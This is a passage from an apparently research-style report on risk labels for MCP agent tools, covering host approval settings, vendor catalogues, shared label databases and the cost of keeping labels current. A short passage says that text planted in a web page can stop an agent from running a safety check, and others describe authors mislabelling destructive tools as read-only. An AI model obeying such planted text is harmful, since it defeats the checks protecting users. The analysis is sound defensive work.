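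When the list is frozen, calls to a tool may fail if the server's author changes the tool so that it no longer matches the saved copy. ChatGPT does not notify the administrator, and the error message does not tell the user to do so. The administrator may therefore first learn that a review is overdue when someone complains that a tool has stopped working.

For apps that support it, ChatGPT lets administrators automatically enable only new actions that read data. This saves work when the company already trusts the vendor. If the author is unknown, this setting could enable a destructive tool falsely labelled read-only, so disabling all new actions is safer. Neither policy changes existing actions.

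Dynamic discovery also lets a developer withdraw a faulty tool almost immediately, which makes it safer in one respect. An organisation could get this benefit without the risk if its host applied removals at once but held new tools for approval.

### What cloud-application ratings can and cannot do

Companies had a similar problem before AI agents, when employees began signing up for online services without asking anyone. Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps gives each service in its catalogue a risk score out of 10, based on facts about the service and its provider, such as security certifications and whether the provider encrypts stored data. An administrator can change the weight of each factor, override the score, and mark the service as sanctioned or unsanctioned.

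This divides the work sensibly between Microsoft, which collects facts that are the same for every customer, and the customers, who each decide how much those facts matter. An override lets the administrator add local knowledge without researching the service from scratch. Defender now extends the practice to MCP. Trent notes that Defender's catalogue has a category for MCP servers, and advises administrators to record each server's risk score and sanctioned status.

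However, a score for a service cannot replace labels on its tools, because a well-run provider with excellent certifications may offer `delete_note`, while an amateur with none may offer a tool that only converts temperatures. The score helps an administrator decide whether to admit a server, but not whether a particular tool should run unattended. A total can also hide the one fact that matters to a company, such as where the provider stores data, so the administrator should look at the individual factors too.

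### Local knowledge and repeated work

No host maker or database could have known about the weekly exports that made `archive_project` acceptable in the earlier example. But most of what an administrator needs to know about a tool is the same for every company that uses it. For example, that vendor deletes archived projects after 30 days for all its customers. If a thousand companies use the server, each administrator has to discover this separately, and some won't. Those who do usually have no way to pass it on, since they record it in their own company's settings. It makes more sense for administrators to take such facts from a shared source and spend their time on accounts, backups and exceptions.

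Small organisations have the most to gain from sharing because they may have nobody to do this work. The products' defaults can make their position worse. In ChatGPT, new apps are generally off on Enterprise plans until an administrator enables them, but apps are on by default on the Business plan. The same defaults apply to a group of Google Drive actions for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Claude offers role-based rules only on Enterprise plans, although owners on the smaller Team plan can still allow or block individual tools for everyone.

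A small organisation can get much of the protection with a few broad rules. It can turn off connectors that nobody needs, block tools that write or delete unless someone's work requires them, and use read-only accounts where the connected service offers them. These rules take little time, but all except the read-only accounts depend on someone having sorted the tools correctly.

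## Shared label databases

If one person discovers that `archive_project` leads to deletion after 30 days, a shared label database could pass that information to every company that uses the tool. The host, or a gateway serving several hosts, would look up each tool in the database. The MCP project has published an interface for registries that supports most of this process, but it has no standard format for tool labels.

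### How a host would look up a label

Suppose a user installs version 1.2.0 of the notes server, whose registered name is `io.github.username/notes`. The host could then take five steps:

1. Request the entry for that name and version. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* defines, the request ends in `/servers/io.github.username%2Fnotes/versions/1.2.0`. The interface also accepts `latest` instead of a number, but the host should ask about the version it is running.
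2. Read the labels from the entry's `_meta` field, where a database can add its own data under a key that contains its name.
3. Check who issued the labels by verifying a digital signature with a key the host already holds.
4. Fetch the tool list from the server, compute each tool's content hash, and treat any label with a different hash as outdated.
5. Merge the remaining labels with those from other accepted labellers, and use MCP's cautious defaults for any tool that has none.

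The official example of added data has a user rating, a download count and a vulnerability count, all for the whole server. Labels for individual tools might look like this:

```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example.labels/tools": {
    "delete_note": {
      "effect": "destroys",
      "evidence": "source code",
      "definition_hash": "sha256:9c1e...",
      "examined": "2026-11-20"
    }
  }
}
```

Each database can choose its own fields, so a host needs separate code for every database it uses.

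The signature in step 3 matters most when one site passes on another's labels, because a secure connection identifies only the site that sent them. An attacker could also resend a genuine but old set of labels from before the database added a warning. Glama's *MCP Trust Registry*, a directory entry for a small open-source project, describes a defence in which each signed set has an expiry date and a number that must increase, and the host stores the last number it accepted. The project has not yet issued a production key, so this defence is not ready for ordinary use.

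Another directory entry, Glama's *Polygraph*, describes a service that grades servers by testing them in a sandbox. The service requires callers to compare hashes, as in step 4, before they pay a server, because the server's tools may have changed since it was graded. It also returns one answer for a server nobody has evaluated and another for a failed lookup. The host should ask the user in both cases, but after a failed lookup it can try again or use a saved label for the same hash. If a failed lookup let the tool run unattended, anyone who could block the connection could disable every warning.

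Polygraph and PolicyLayer both offer lookups as MCP tools. PolicyLayer's *The MCP server that vets MCP servers* suggests instructing the agent to check every server before installing it. This requires no changes to the host, but it works only if the model runs the check and acts on the result. Text planted in a web page might stop it from doing so, whereas a check in the host's code is harder to bypass.

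### What a lookup reveals

Each lookup reveals to the database operator that someone at a particular network address is interested in a particular server. A company that looks up all its servers gives the operator a list of its software suppliers, and the name of an internal server could disclose a confidential project. At PolicyLayer, looking up an unknown server also queues it for scanning. If the host repeats the lookup before every call, the operator can also see when the agent uses each tool.

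Snyk's Agent Scan, which checks the servers and skills installed on a computer, sends tool descriptions and skills to Snyk as well as names, but Snyk says it does not store or log the contents and results of tool calls. Descriptions of internal tools can be confidential too, so an administrator should exclude internal servers from outside lookups.

Downloading the whole database avoids most of this disclosure. *PICS* (Resnick and Miller, 1996) suggested this for the 1990s web-page labelling standard of the same name. PolicyLayer says in *Know what an MCP server can do before you connect it* that it sells nightly copies of its catalogue, which customers can search on their own machines. The operator then knows who has a copy but not which entries they read. A local copy can be a day out of date, so the customer may want to combine it with a feed of changes.

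### What the official registry vouches for

Server authors already publish in the official MCP registry, which launched as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Its maintainers have chosen not to rate servers, although it would be an obvious place for risk labels.

According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, anyone publishing a server to the registry must prove that they control the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name. A host can therefore be fairly confident that the owner of the GitHub account `username` published `io.github.username/notes`. The check does not establish whether that owner is honest or what the server's tools do. The registry leaves code scanning to package registries such as npm and to *subregistries*, which copy its entries and add their own information.

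Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users of the registry's data to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they keep buggy servers and those with security vulnerabilities. They probably wouldn't remove a server for falsely labeling `delete_note` as read-only if the author had made an honest mistake. A removed entry normally stays readable with its status changed to "deleted", so a host has to check the status before relying on an entry.

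This limited role is deliberate. The security company Socket reported that the group behind the registry planned to leave security scanning and ranking to others in the first release. Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, dated April 2026, still excludes ranking servers or choosing between them for users. The documentation advises host makers to connect to a subregistry instead of the official registry. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* mentions that a subregistry can add ratings, usage statistics and security audits. An official listing is therefore evidence of who published a server, and a host should not relax any precaution because of it.

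### What existing databases label

PolicyLayer's commercial catalogue comes closest to a large database of tool capabilities. PolicyLayer's *MCP tool risk levels* gives these counts:

| Level | What the tools do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Only read data | 585,445 |
| Medium | Create or change data reversibly | 228,845 |
| High | Have effects that depend on the arguments, such as running scripts | 76,814 |
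| Critical | Permanently delete or overwrite data, or move money | 58,816 |

The counts add up to about 950,000 tools, but PolicyLayer also advertises a total of 515,000. The larger figure may include several versions of the same tool.

PolicyLayer rates tools that send notifications "high" rather than "critical", although nobody can unsend a message. A host that asked the user only about critical tools would let notification tools run without asking. More seriously, PolicyLayer derives its labels from each tool's name, description and input schema, so they cannot reveal a side effect that the tool's author left out. PolicyLayer's *What are MCP Tool Annotations?* nevertheless presents the labels as independent verification of what authors declare.

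Most other catalogues rate whole servers. Manifold, a security start-up, scores each server on its publisher's record and the risks in its declared tools, and had covered more than 7,700 servers by May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Manifold scores 7,700 MCP servers in Manifest expansion* (2026). Docker ties each server it builds to a particular version of the source code, has AI agents review changes, and marks official publishers. Stacklok checks signatures to confirm that server packages in its curated registry came from the expected source code. A host could use these checks to identify the code it is running, but it would still need a label for what that code does.

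A large index may contain few measurements. *Dominion Observatory* listed 47,565 projects in October 2026 but had runtime measurements for only 319. Francis reviewed only 13 servers in *MCP Security Directory* and left ten unscored because there was too little public evidence.

No community-maintained database of individual tools' capabilities appears to be in real use. The nearest equivalent is Brethof AI's *awesome-mcp-servers*, an open list on GitHub with 95 entries, many of them tagged "read-only" or "mutating". The tags apply to whole servers. A server for the note-taking program Obsidian is tagged "mutating" because it can edit and delete notes, so a host that relied on the tag would have to ask the user even before reading a note.

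| Catalogue | Who runs it | What it labels | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyLayer | A company | Tools' capabilities | Names, descriptions and schemas |
| Snyk Agent Scan | A company | Threats in installed servers and skills | Tool descriptions and skill contents |
| Stacklok | A company | Where a server's package came from | Signatures and build records |
| Polygraph | A grading service | Servers' behaviour under attack | Sandbox tests |
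| Brethof AI | A company, with an open list | Whether a server changes anything | Unstated |
| MCP Observatory | One developer | Servers' risks and tools' permissions | Public records, listings and automated scans |

Hosts rarely use shared label databases to decide when to ask the user. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts, and those with an approval step relied on fixed prompts, annotations or a classifier.

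### How MCP Observatory separates evidence from guesses

MCP Observatory, Schipper's index of servers, labels each statement it publishes by the type of evidence behind it. "Attested" means a verifiable record exists, such as a published vulnerability or a signed record of how a package was built. "Reported" means the statement is repeated from a registry or directory. "Inferred" covers keyword matches, scores and other automated guesses, which Schipper treats as reasons to review a server, not as verdicts.

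On 6 September 2026 the index held 74,101 servers. Only 5,143 of them had packages on npm or PyPI, the main JavaScript and Python package registries, and 2,122 of those had a signed build record. This record shows where a package came from but not what its tools do, so a server with one could still delete all of a user's notes.

Another 18,946 servers had a "reported" signal from the official registry, and 51 had one from a directory. The official registry verifies only the publisher's name, so these signals are weak evidence of safety.

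Most of the data was inferred. Scans had produced 45,525 safety findings on 17,852 servers, and more than half of these findings (24,373) were instances of a single code pattern rated at the lowest severity. Results suggesting that a server was safe were no more reliable. The index had collected 496,883 tools from 33,222 servers, and its keyword detector found no risky permission on 82% of those servers. Schipper points out that this shows only that the keywords were missing.

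The Observatory also displays "insufficient evidence" in place of an A or B for servers whose source code it hasn't read. This applied to 1,944 servers. Another 101 servers with unread code had poor grades, which Schipper keeps because reading the code could only reveal further problems. A tool database could likewise withhold the "read-only" label until someone has examined the tool's code.

### Why third-party web labels faded

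The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, developed PICS so that parents could block unsuitable pages without governments restricting what websites published. A site could include its own label in a page, or the parent's software could request one from a *label bureau*, a server that supplied labels for other people's pages. Resnick and Miller describe labels with an issuer, a date, an expiry date and a rating in each category. A label could also include a hash of the page and a digital signature. W3C's rule language for PICS let a parent name a bureau and ignore the labels that websites gave themselves.

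PICS therefore had nearly all the technical features that a tool label database needs, but it lacked a supply of labels. MIT CSAIL's *PICS Label Bureau Resource List* recorded no free public bureaus in August 1996, though other bureaus sold or demonstrated ratings. W3C's *PICS Third-Party Rating* lists Cyber Patrol and NetShepherd, which used human reviewers, and EvaluWeb, which analysed pages by computer. Some bureaus worked only with their own vendor's software, although PICS was supposed to let parents choose software and labels separately.

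*ICRAfail* (Archer, 2009) describes the best-known effort to label websites, run by the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), where Archer worked for more than eight years. ICRA asked sites to label themselves with its vocabulary. Its database contained about 100,000 sites, but Archer doubts that even 10,000 ever displayed a label. Many companies on ICRA's own board never labelled their sites.

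Because so few sites had labels, parents could either block most of the web or let through most of the material they wanted to avoid. This made the filter nearly useless, so websites had little reason to add labels. ICRA hoped to solve this by getting the 100 most popular sites to add labels, but it could not persuade them.

ICRA also hoped that child-welfare groups and other trusted organisations would publish ready-made filter settings. Almost none did, because a single wrongly blocked or permitted site could damage their reputation. Member companies contributed about £30,000 at a time for filtering software, which Archer considers far too little. A later version let outside filters label sites automatically, which could have filled the gaps. But it was unreliable, and some users had to reformat their hard drives to remove it.

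W3C's *PICS Superseded by POWDER* (2009) withdrew the recommendation to develop PICS software and pointed developers to POWDER instead. In a 2011 mailing-list exchange involving Archer, a participant said the replacement technologies were not widely used for PICS's original purpose.

Archer's account is mainly evidence about labels that authors supply voluntarily, so it doesn't show that outside labelling must fail. A tool database can label servers without their authors' cooperation. Hosts can also ask the user about an unlabelled tool, which PICS filters couldn't do. Low coverage would then mean more prompts, but existing labels would still be useful. The other problems apply more directly to a tool database, which needs hosts that read its labels, money for reliable software, and an organisation willing to be blamed for mistakes.

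### What the National Vulnerability Database shows about accuracy

Scanners and companies around the world rely on the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws. Each flaw has an identifier called a CVE number. Analysts add further information, including a CWE label, which names the type of weakness that caused the flaw. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the database, cut back this work in 2024, and a backlog of unanalysed records built up.

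*How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) checked the weakness labels of 15,556 flaws in open-source software. The study's AI system read each flaw's description, the relevant code and the change that fixed it, then chose a label from the official definitions. A second component judged whether the existing NVD label was defensible.

| Existing NVD label | Share of flaws |
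|---|---|
| Exactly matches the system's choice | 49.70% |
| Differs, but is defensible | 31.37% |
| Conflicts with the evidence | 3.63% |

The remaining 15% fell into none of these groups. The true share of exact matches may be higher, because the system's label was correct in only 85 of 100 test cases. People reviewed all 564 labels that appeared to conflict with the evidence and confirmed that 434 were wrong.

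Many of the labels confirmed as wrong described a flaw's consequence instead of its cause. In one case, a program picked random numbers for a type of encryption that must never use the same number twice with the same key. A repeat could let an attacker recover an authentication key and forge messages. The NVD label described exposed information, so someone searching for this misuse of encryption would not have found the flaw. Such mistakes are hard to correct with simple rules because nearly 95% of the pairs of wrong and right labels occurred only once.

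Labels for tools should be easier to get right, since choosing between "reads", "changes" and "destroys" takes less judgement than choosing from a long list of overlapping weaknesses. But Nong and colleagues also found problems that a simpler vocabulary wouldn't solve. Labels for critical flaws were no more accurate than those for medium ones. Later updates to NVD sometimes introduced a wrong label when a correct one already existed. The share of labels that conflicted with the evidence rose from roughly 1–3% in 2017–2018 to 3–6% in 2021–2026.

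Accuracy varied more with the organisation that assigned the CVE than with the year, project, programming language or severity. This is good evidence for recording who assigned each tool label and publishing each labeller's error rate. A host could then reject labels from an unreliable contributor and keep using the rest of the database.

The backlog shows the risk of depending on one operator. A company that searches only by weakness label will miss every flaw that nobody has labelled yet. A tool database should therefore show how many tools are waiting for labels and for how long, and its licence should let somebody else continue the work if the operator stops.

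### Rules for a community database

A community database could accept labels from anyone, including the server's author, if each submission identified the submitter and included evidence that others could check. Deliberate errors could come from the author, who gains from a false "read-only" label, or from a rival, who gains from a false "destroys" label.

A reviewer with no connection to the server's author should have to confirm any reassuring label. The registry's ownership check can reveal when authors label their own servers, but not when they use a second account. Assigning reviewers at random from an established group, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, would make it harder for an author to arrange a friendly review. Anyone who submits a warning should have to cite the code or supply a test that someone else can repeat. Operators could also mix tools with known labels into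 each reviewer's work to measure careless and deliberate errors.

Existing services have avoided some of these problems by limiting who can contribute or what the service itself claims. Snyk accepts bug reports and suggestions but no outside contributions to Agent Scan's code. PolicyLayer accuses a server of falsely claiming to be official only if the server makes that claim, the brand is in PolicyLayer's verified records, and nothing links the server to the brand. PolicyLayer publishes the evidence and lets anyone dispute the result. It also publishes entries for certain well-known servers only after a hand-checked set of records passes.

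People who disagree with a Polygraph grade can rerun the same open-source test. This is a good way to settle whether a tool contacted an unexpected address, but it cannot settle whether archiving a project that will be deleted a month later counts as destroying it, because somebody has to interpret the definition. The official registry takes appeals against removal as public GitHub issues, which its own maintainers handle. A label database would do better to send an appeal to someone who had not worked on the original label and whose employer does not compete with the server's author.

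A warning should stay in force while it is being disputed, with a note that someone has challenged it. Otherwise an author could suspend any warning just by objecting. The extra prompts harm an innocent author, so the database needs a deadline for settling disputes. It also needs to send corrections to every host that copied the label, since the MeetingTV dispute showed that a false warning can persist after its source has changed.

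This work needs funding, and Resnick and Miller listed several sources in 1996, including donations, levies on members, and fees from subscribers, redistributors or the labelled sites. Polygraph charges a one-time $1 for a requested grade, while PolicyLayer normally charges $499 a month for full access to its data. A levy on host makers would avoid charging server authors for reviews of their own work, though the largest contributors might still expect lenient treatment for their own servers.

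The MCP Trust Registry project has careful rules that separate the powers to scan, approve, publish and sign, but its catalogue covers only 31 servers and shows grades for 23 of them. Those grades have not changed since July 2026, when the project turned off its weekly scans. Founders of a community database should secure several years of funding for reviewers before asking hosts to depend on it.

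## Covering thousands of tools and keeping labels current

Server authors publish new tools and change old ones every day, so labellers have to keep updating their database. How much work this takes depends on how many tools there are, how often they change, and whether the labellers try to cover all of them or only those that people use.

### How many servers there are

The official registry grew from 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 to 24,135 on 22 August, or by about 195 a day, according to two complete counts by Afsar. Wider counts are several times larger. Schipper's index, for example, held 74,101 servers in September.

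The totals differ mainly because researchers count different things. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) gathered 78,302 candidate projects in June from five directories, six package registries and code searches. It merged entries that pointed to the same repository, but did not measure how many candidates were servers. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) searched GitHub in the same month for 24 MCP-related terms and got 325,580 results. Removing duplicates left 148,919 repositories, including many that only use MCP. Dropping empty, inactive and very small projects left 33,319. Stein began with 73,338 candidates and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars, and anything that was not a server with clearly described tools.

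Server directories also overlap little. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared three of them and found that only 862 servers were listed in all three, while 3,494 were listed on MCP.so alone.

About half of the registry's servers failed to respond or start when Trofimov and Novikov and Afsar tried them, and many of those may never need labels.

Growth is also faster outside the registry. In the thirty days to 6 September, Schipper counted an average of 418 new repositories containing an MCP server and 3,657 new releases a day. Monthly new repositories rose from 2,539 in February to 12,621 in August. These counts are probably too low, because the index lacks a creation date for about one server in seven and a crawler finds the newest repositories last.

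### How long labelling would take

Suppose a person needs two minutes to label a tool. The figure is an assumption. AgentBound's researchers took about that long per tool to write permission lists, but complicated code would take longer. For the 98,291 tools that Trofimov and Novikov found on remote servers, the sum is:

98,291 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 3,300 hours

One full-time employee would need about two years, so a small team could finish in a few months. New servers are the bigger problem. The servers in Schipper's index with known tools have 15 each on average, and Afsar's random sample gives 14. At 15 tools each, the registry's 195 new servers a day would need:

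195 × 15 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 98 hours a day

Labeling the new tools would take about 17 full-time employees. Every five weeks, they would label as many tools as were in the original backlog. This estimate is too high if half of the new servers don't work, but too low for a database that covers more than the registry. Labeling the 418 new repositories created each day would take about 209 hours.

Reusing labels would not save much work. Afsar compared the names and descriptions of 2,756 tools and found no near-duplicates between different servers. Other researchers have found a lot of copied code among MCP projects, so a labeller who reads code may find more to reuse. One publisher supplied 45% of the remote tools, or nearly 1,500 hours of work, but its servers may have enough in common to label in batches.

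Updates could take even more time to label than new servers. Ameur and colleagues compared the tool lists of successive releases and found that a new release changed the definitions of 0.3 existing tools on average for official reference servers, but 8.3 for popular servers from other publishers. If all 3,657 daily releases resembled those of the reference servers, relabelling would take about 40 hours of work a day. If they resembled those of the popular servers, it would take about 1,000. That range is too wide to budget from, but even the lower figure would add five full-time jobs to cover weekdays alone, and more to cover weekends.

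Few organisations could afford this, so a model would have to write most of the labels. The model itself is cheap. At about six cents a tool, the approximate price of one scanner that reads code, the registry's new tools would cost about $175 a day. The larger expense is human review, again at two minutes per tool:

| What people do | 98,291 existing tools | Each day's new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Label every tool | 3,276 hours | 98 hours |
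| Review every label that lets a tool run unattended | 2,579 hours | 77 hours |
| Review a random tenth of the labels | 328 hours | 10 hours |
| Review one label in a hundred | 33 hours | 1 hour |

Reviewing only the reassuring labels saves little time, because a model with the error rates Yan measured would clear nearly four fifths of all tools. Reviewing a random tenth saves far more time, but reviewers would find only about 285 of the roughly 2,850 destructive tools that the model had cleared. A random sample works well for measuring the error rate, but to prevent the most harm in the same hours, reviewers should start with the tools that agents use most.

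### Covering most use instead of most tools

A small share of tools accounts for much of the use. In Stein's collection, official servers from companies such as PayPal, Stripe and GitHub have 8,469 of the 177,436 tools (4.8%) but 45 million of the 78 million downloads (58%). Labelling their tools would take about 280 hours, or a month's work for two people, compared with 5,900 hours for the whole collection.

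Download counts are only a rough measure of how much a server is used. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records, which leave out remote servers. The records also include installations that nobody uses, and they count a server again each time someone installs it on a new virtual machine. The number of tool calls would be a better measure. No public count across hosts appears to exist, but a host's maker could count the calls in its own application.

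Downloads are less concentrated for agent skills, a second point of comparison. *After the Party* examined 65,175 listings and found that the most downloaded 1% had 21% of all downloads, the top 10% had 47%, and the bottom half had 19%. If use of MCP servers followed this pattern, a labeller who covered the top 10% of servers would miss more than half of all use.

Popular tools are also harder to label than average. Tools that change something make up 36% of Stein's collection but 65% of downloads. Tools on servers that give access to a browser, a whole computer or another unrestricted environment make up 14% of the collection but 45% of downloads. The risk of these tools depends heavily on their arguments, so two minutes may be too short to label one, and the correct label will often still require a prompt. Labels covering 58% of use would therefore remove far fewer than 58% of prompts.

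Coverage also varies widely between users, which an average doesn't show. Someone who connects only to servers from large software companies might find every tool labelled, while someone who depends on a niche server might find none. One of Stein's examples is a server for executing financial trades whose downloads come mainly from Cyprus. It can move its users' money, but it might never rank high in a worldwide list. A company's internal servers don't appear in such a list, and a server published last week has had no time to move up it.

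There is little reason to think that obscure servers are safer than popular ones. *Same Name, Different Server* scanned the code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses and compared the results with their GitHub stars. The scanner flagged serious weaknesses in 18.6% of servers in the second-lowest tenth by popularity and 7.5% in the top tenth. The pattern in between was irregular and many of the reports were false alarms, so popularity is a poor guide to safety. A labeller could reserve some review time for tools that users ask about, and for any tool that can move money or delete data, however few people use it.

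### How quickly registry entries change

A correct label can become wrong when the author updates the tool. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured how quickly the official registry's entries change. An automated job checked the registry every four hours and saved a copy whenever it had changed, producing 120 snapshots over 88.6 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. In that time the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. Bharti computed one hash for each server's whole entry and another for its description, which the registry limits to 100 characters.

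| Period | Entries expected to change, from the daily rate | Entries that changed | Descriptions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figure for entries is the most reliable because three groups of servers, followed over separate 30-day periods, gave similar results of 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figures are less reliable because they come mostly from servers that were in the registry when it was still small.

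The expected figures are too high because they assume that every entry is equally likely to change each day, when in fact the same servers change repeatedly. Three quarters of the registry's servers never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. In a typical interval, entries changed at a rate of 1.465% a day. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, the share that changed at least once in 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or 35.8%. In a more extreme case, where one of 100 servers changed every day and the other 99 never changed, the daily rate would be 1% and the formula would give 26 servers changing within 30 days, although only one would.

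*Same Name, Different Server* found that 4,547 servers had changed, or 21% of the whole registry, which is close to Bharti's result. The paper's other figure, that half had changed, seems to describe a much less stable registry because it counts only servers with several versions.

Rechecking only the servers that change most would miss many later changes, even though changes are so concentrated. Bharti ranked servers by their changes in the first part of the period, then checked which ones changed afterwards. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught 26–29% of the known servers whose entries later changed, but only about 20% of those whose descriptions did.

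Servers whose descriptions changed in the first half of the period were nearly five times as likely as others to change them in the second. But only 5% of servers had changed their description in the first half, so the ranking is arbitrary beyond the top 5%. About half of the later description changes occurred on servers that joined the registry after the ranking. Counting those, rechecking the top 5% caught only 9–12% of all the servers whose descriptions changed.

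Bharti therefore recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and sweeping the whole registry regularly to pick up new servers and anything missed. In the last 30 days of the study, hash changes would have triggered about 39 rechecks a day. Sweeping 19,000 servers would add about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly, or 630 if done monthly. A model could manage this workload, but a few human reviewers could not.

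New servers need the most attention because they change most often. Among the servers Bharti could follow for ten weeks, entries changed about two thirds less often in the tenth week than in the first. In *Same Name, Different Server*, three quarters of the servers that changed made their first change within a week. A model should label a new server at once, but human review can usually wait a week or two for the author to finish early corrections, unless the server is already popular.

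### How quickly the tools themselves change

Bharti's figures describe registry text, which contains no tool definitions. An author can add `delete_note` to a server, or rewrite the code behind `list_notes`, without changing the registry entry. The 11.9% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many tool labels go out of date in a month.

Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and requested each release's tool list. Between successive releases, 1,197 existing tools changed their input schema and another 807 changed only a title or description. Server developers also added 907 tools, which had no earlier label to reuse. The sample covers official reference servers and popular npm packages but excludes remote servers, and a few packages account for many of the changes.

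Some of this work can be automated. Ameur and colleagues propose a rule that keeps a user's approval valid after an update if the new version accepts no argument values that the old one would have rejected. The approval would stand if `list_notes` stopped offering one of its sort orders, but lapse if it gained an argument that names a folder. On existing tools, this rule would have required 645 new approvals, compared with 2,004 if every change to the definition counted. A label database could use the same rule to cut its review time for these packages from 67 hours to 22. But the rule doesn't cover descriptions. If the vendor of `archive_project` added a sentence about the 30-day deletion, the old label would remain, so a model should also reread every changed description.

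There is much less evidence about changes in behaviour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*ProbeID*, 2026) recorded how tools on 16 published servers responded to a set of test inputs, then repeated the calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven of 59 tools gave different responses even though the servers' version numbers stayed the same. Three of the changes followed a reinstallation of the same version, perhaps because another package the server relied on had changed. The sample is too small to establish how often tools change, and a changed response doesn't necessarily affect a tool's risk.

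*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that a call to version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, could change data even in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 refused the same call in all five test runs. A "reads" label for that mode would have been true only for the newer version, and comparing tool definitions could not have revealed the difference.

Registry entries last much longer than the remote servers in *Exposed by Design*, many of which were probably temporary deployments, so an entry is poor evidence that a server still runs. Bharti found that 885 servers vanished from the registry at some point, but only 133 were missing at the end of the study. A database should keep a vanished server's labels and compare hashes if it returns, since the entry had changed in 43 of the 778 returns Bharti recorded.

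No study appears to have tracked the live tool lists of a large sample of remote servers over time. A database operator, which needs to fetch these lists anyway, could do so by saving each one.

### What to do with a stale label

Even automated labellers fall behind. In September, 20,417 of the 72,010 grades that Schipper classified by age were stale and another 8,010 were pending. Until somebody rechecks a tool, the host needs a policy for its old label. The merging rule already keeps old warnings in force, so the policy only needs to cover labels that let a tool run unattended.

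| Policy | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the label until someone replaces it | No extra prompts | A tool that has become dangerous runs unattended |
| Let the label expire on a fixed date | Limits the harm from hidden changes | Harmless tools lose their labels too |
| Ask the user once the definition changes | Responds at once to visible changes | More prompts, and the host must be able to ask |
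| Stay on the labelled version | The label still fits the code | Delays security fixes; impossible for most remote servers |

Hosts mostly keep old approvals when a tool changes. Ameur and colleagues found none among eight MCP products that asked for new approval when a tool began to accept more arguments, though they could not determine what two of the products did. Keeping the label is often harmless. Of the 580 schema changes that left every old call valid, they confirmed only 76 that added or widened an argument controlling something important, such as where data goes or how a command runs. But a dishonest author can wait for a favourable label and then make such a change.

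Expiry dates are a poor way to catch visible changes. Bharti also runs a scanner, and 747 of its 18,543 stored verdicts (4%) were about descriptions that the registry no longer published. Only 13 of those verdicts had expired. About half of the 747 were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. The scanner now rejects any copy more than 24 hours old, which is a sensible rule for other labellers too.

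Expiry is more useful against changes that no hash can detect, but only if somebody repeats the original examination. If a program renews every label whose hash still matches, the new date adds no evidence about the code. Re-examining all 98,291 tools every 30 days would take about 109 hours of human work a day, and every 90 days about 36. Short limits therefore make sense only for selected tools, such as widely used ones on remote servers whose operators the host has no other reason to trust.

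Asking the user is the safest response to a changed definition, but most applications Majeed and colleagues studied have no approval step, and an agent running overnight has nobody to ask. Ameur and colleagues also worry that users would approve even the 645 requests from their own rule without reading them.

A host can often keep a local server's label current by continuing to run the labelled version with the same dependencies. But the host then misses any fixes in later versions. For example, a host that stayed on DBHub 0.22.2 while waiting for a new label would have kept a version whose read-only mode could change data.

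A database operator with a small staff could combine these policies in a schedule:

- **When a server appears:** have a model label its tools the same day, and have a person review the popular or potentially costly ones after a week or two.
- **When a definition changes:** suspend labels that let the tool run unattended, keep warnings, and have the model relabel the tool.
- **Every week:** fetch every remote server's tool list and compare the hashes. The official registry had about 13,200 servers with a remote address in August, so this means about 1,900 requests a day.
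- **Every three months:** repeat the full examination of the most used tools. For a group the size of Stein's 8,469 official tools, this would take about three hours a day.
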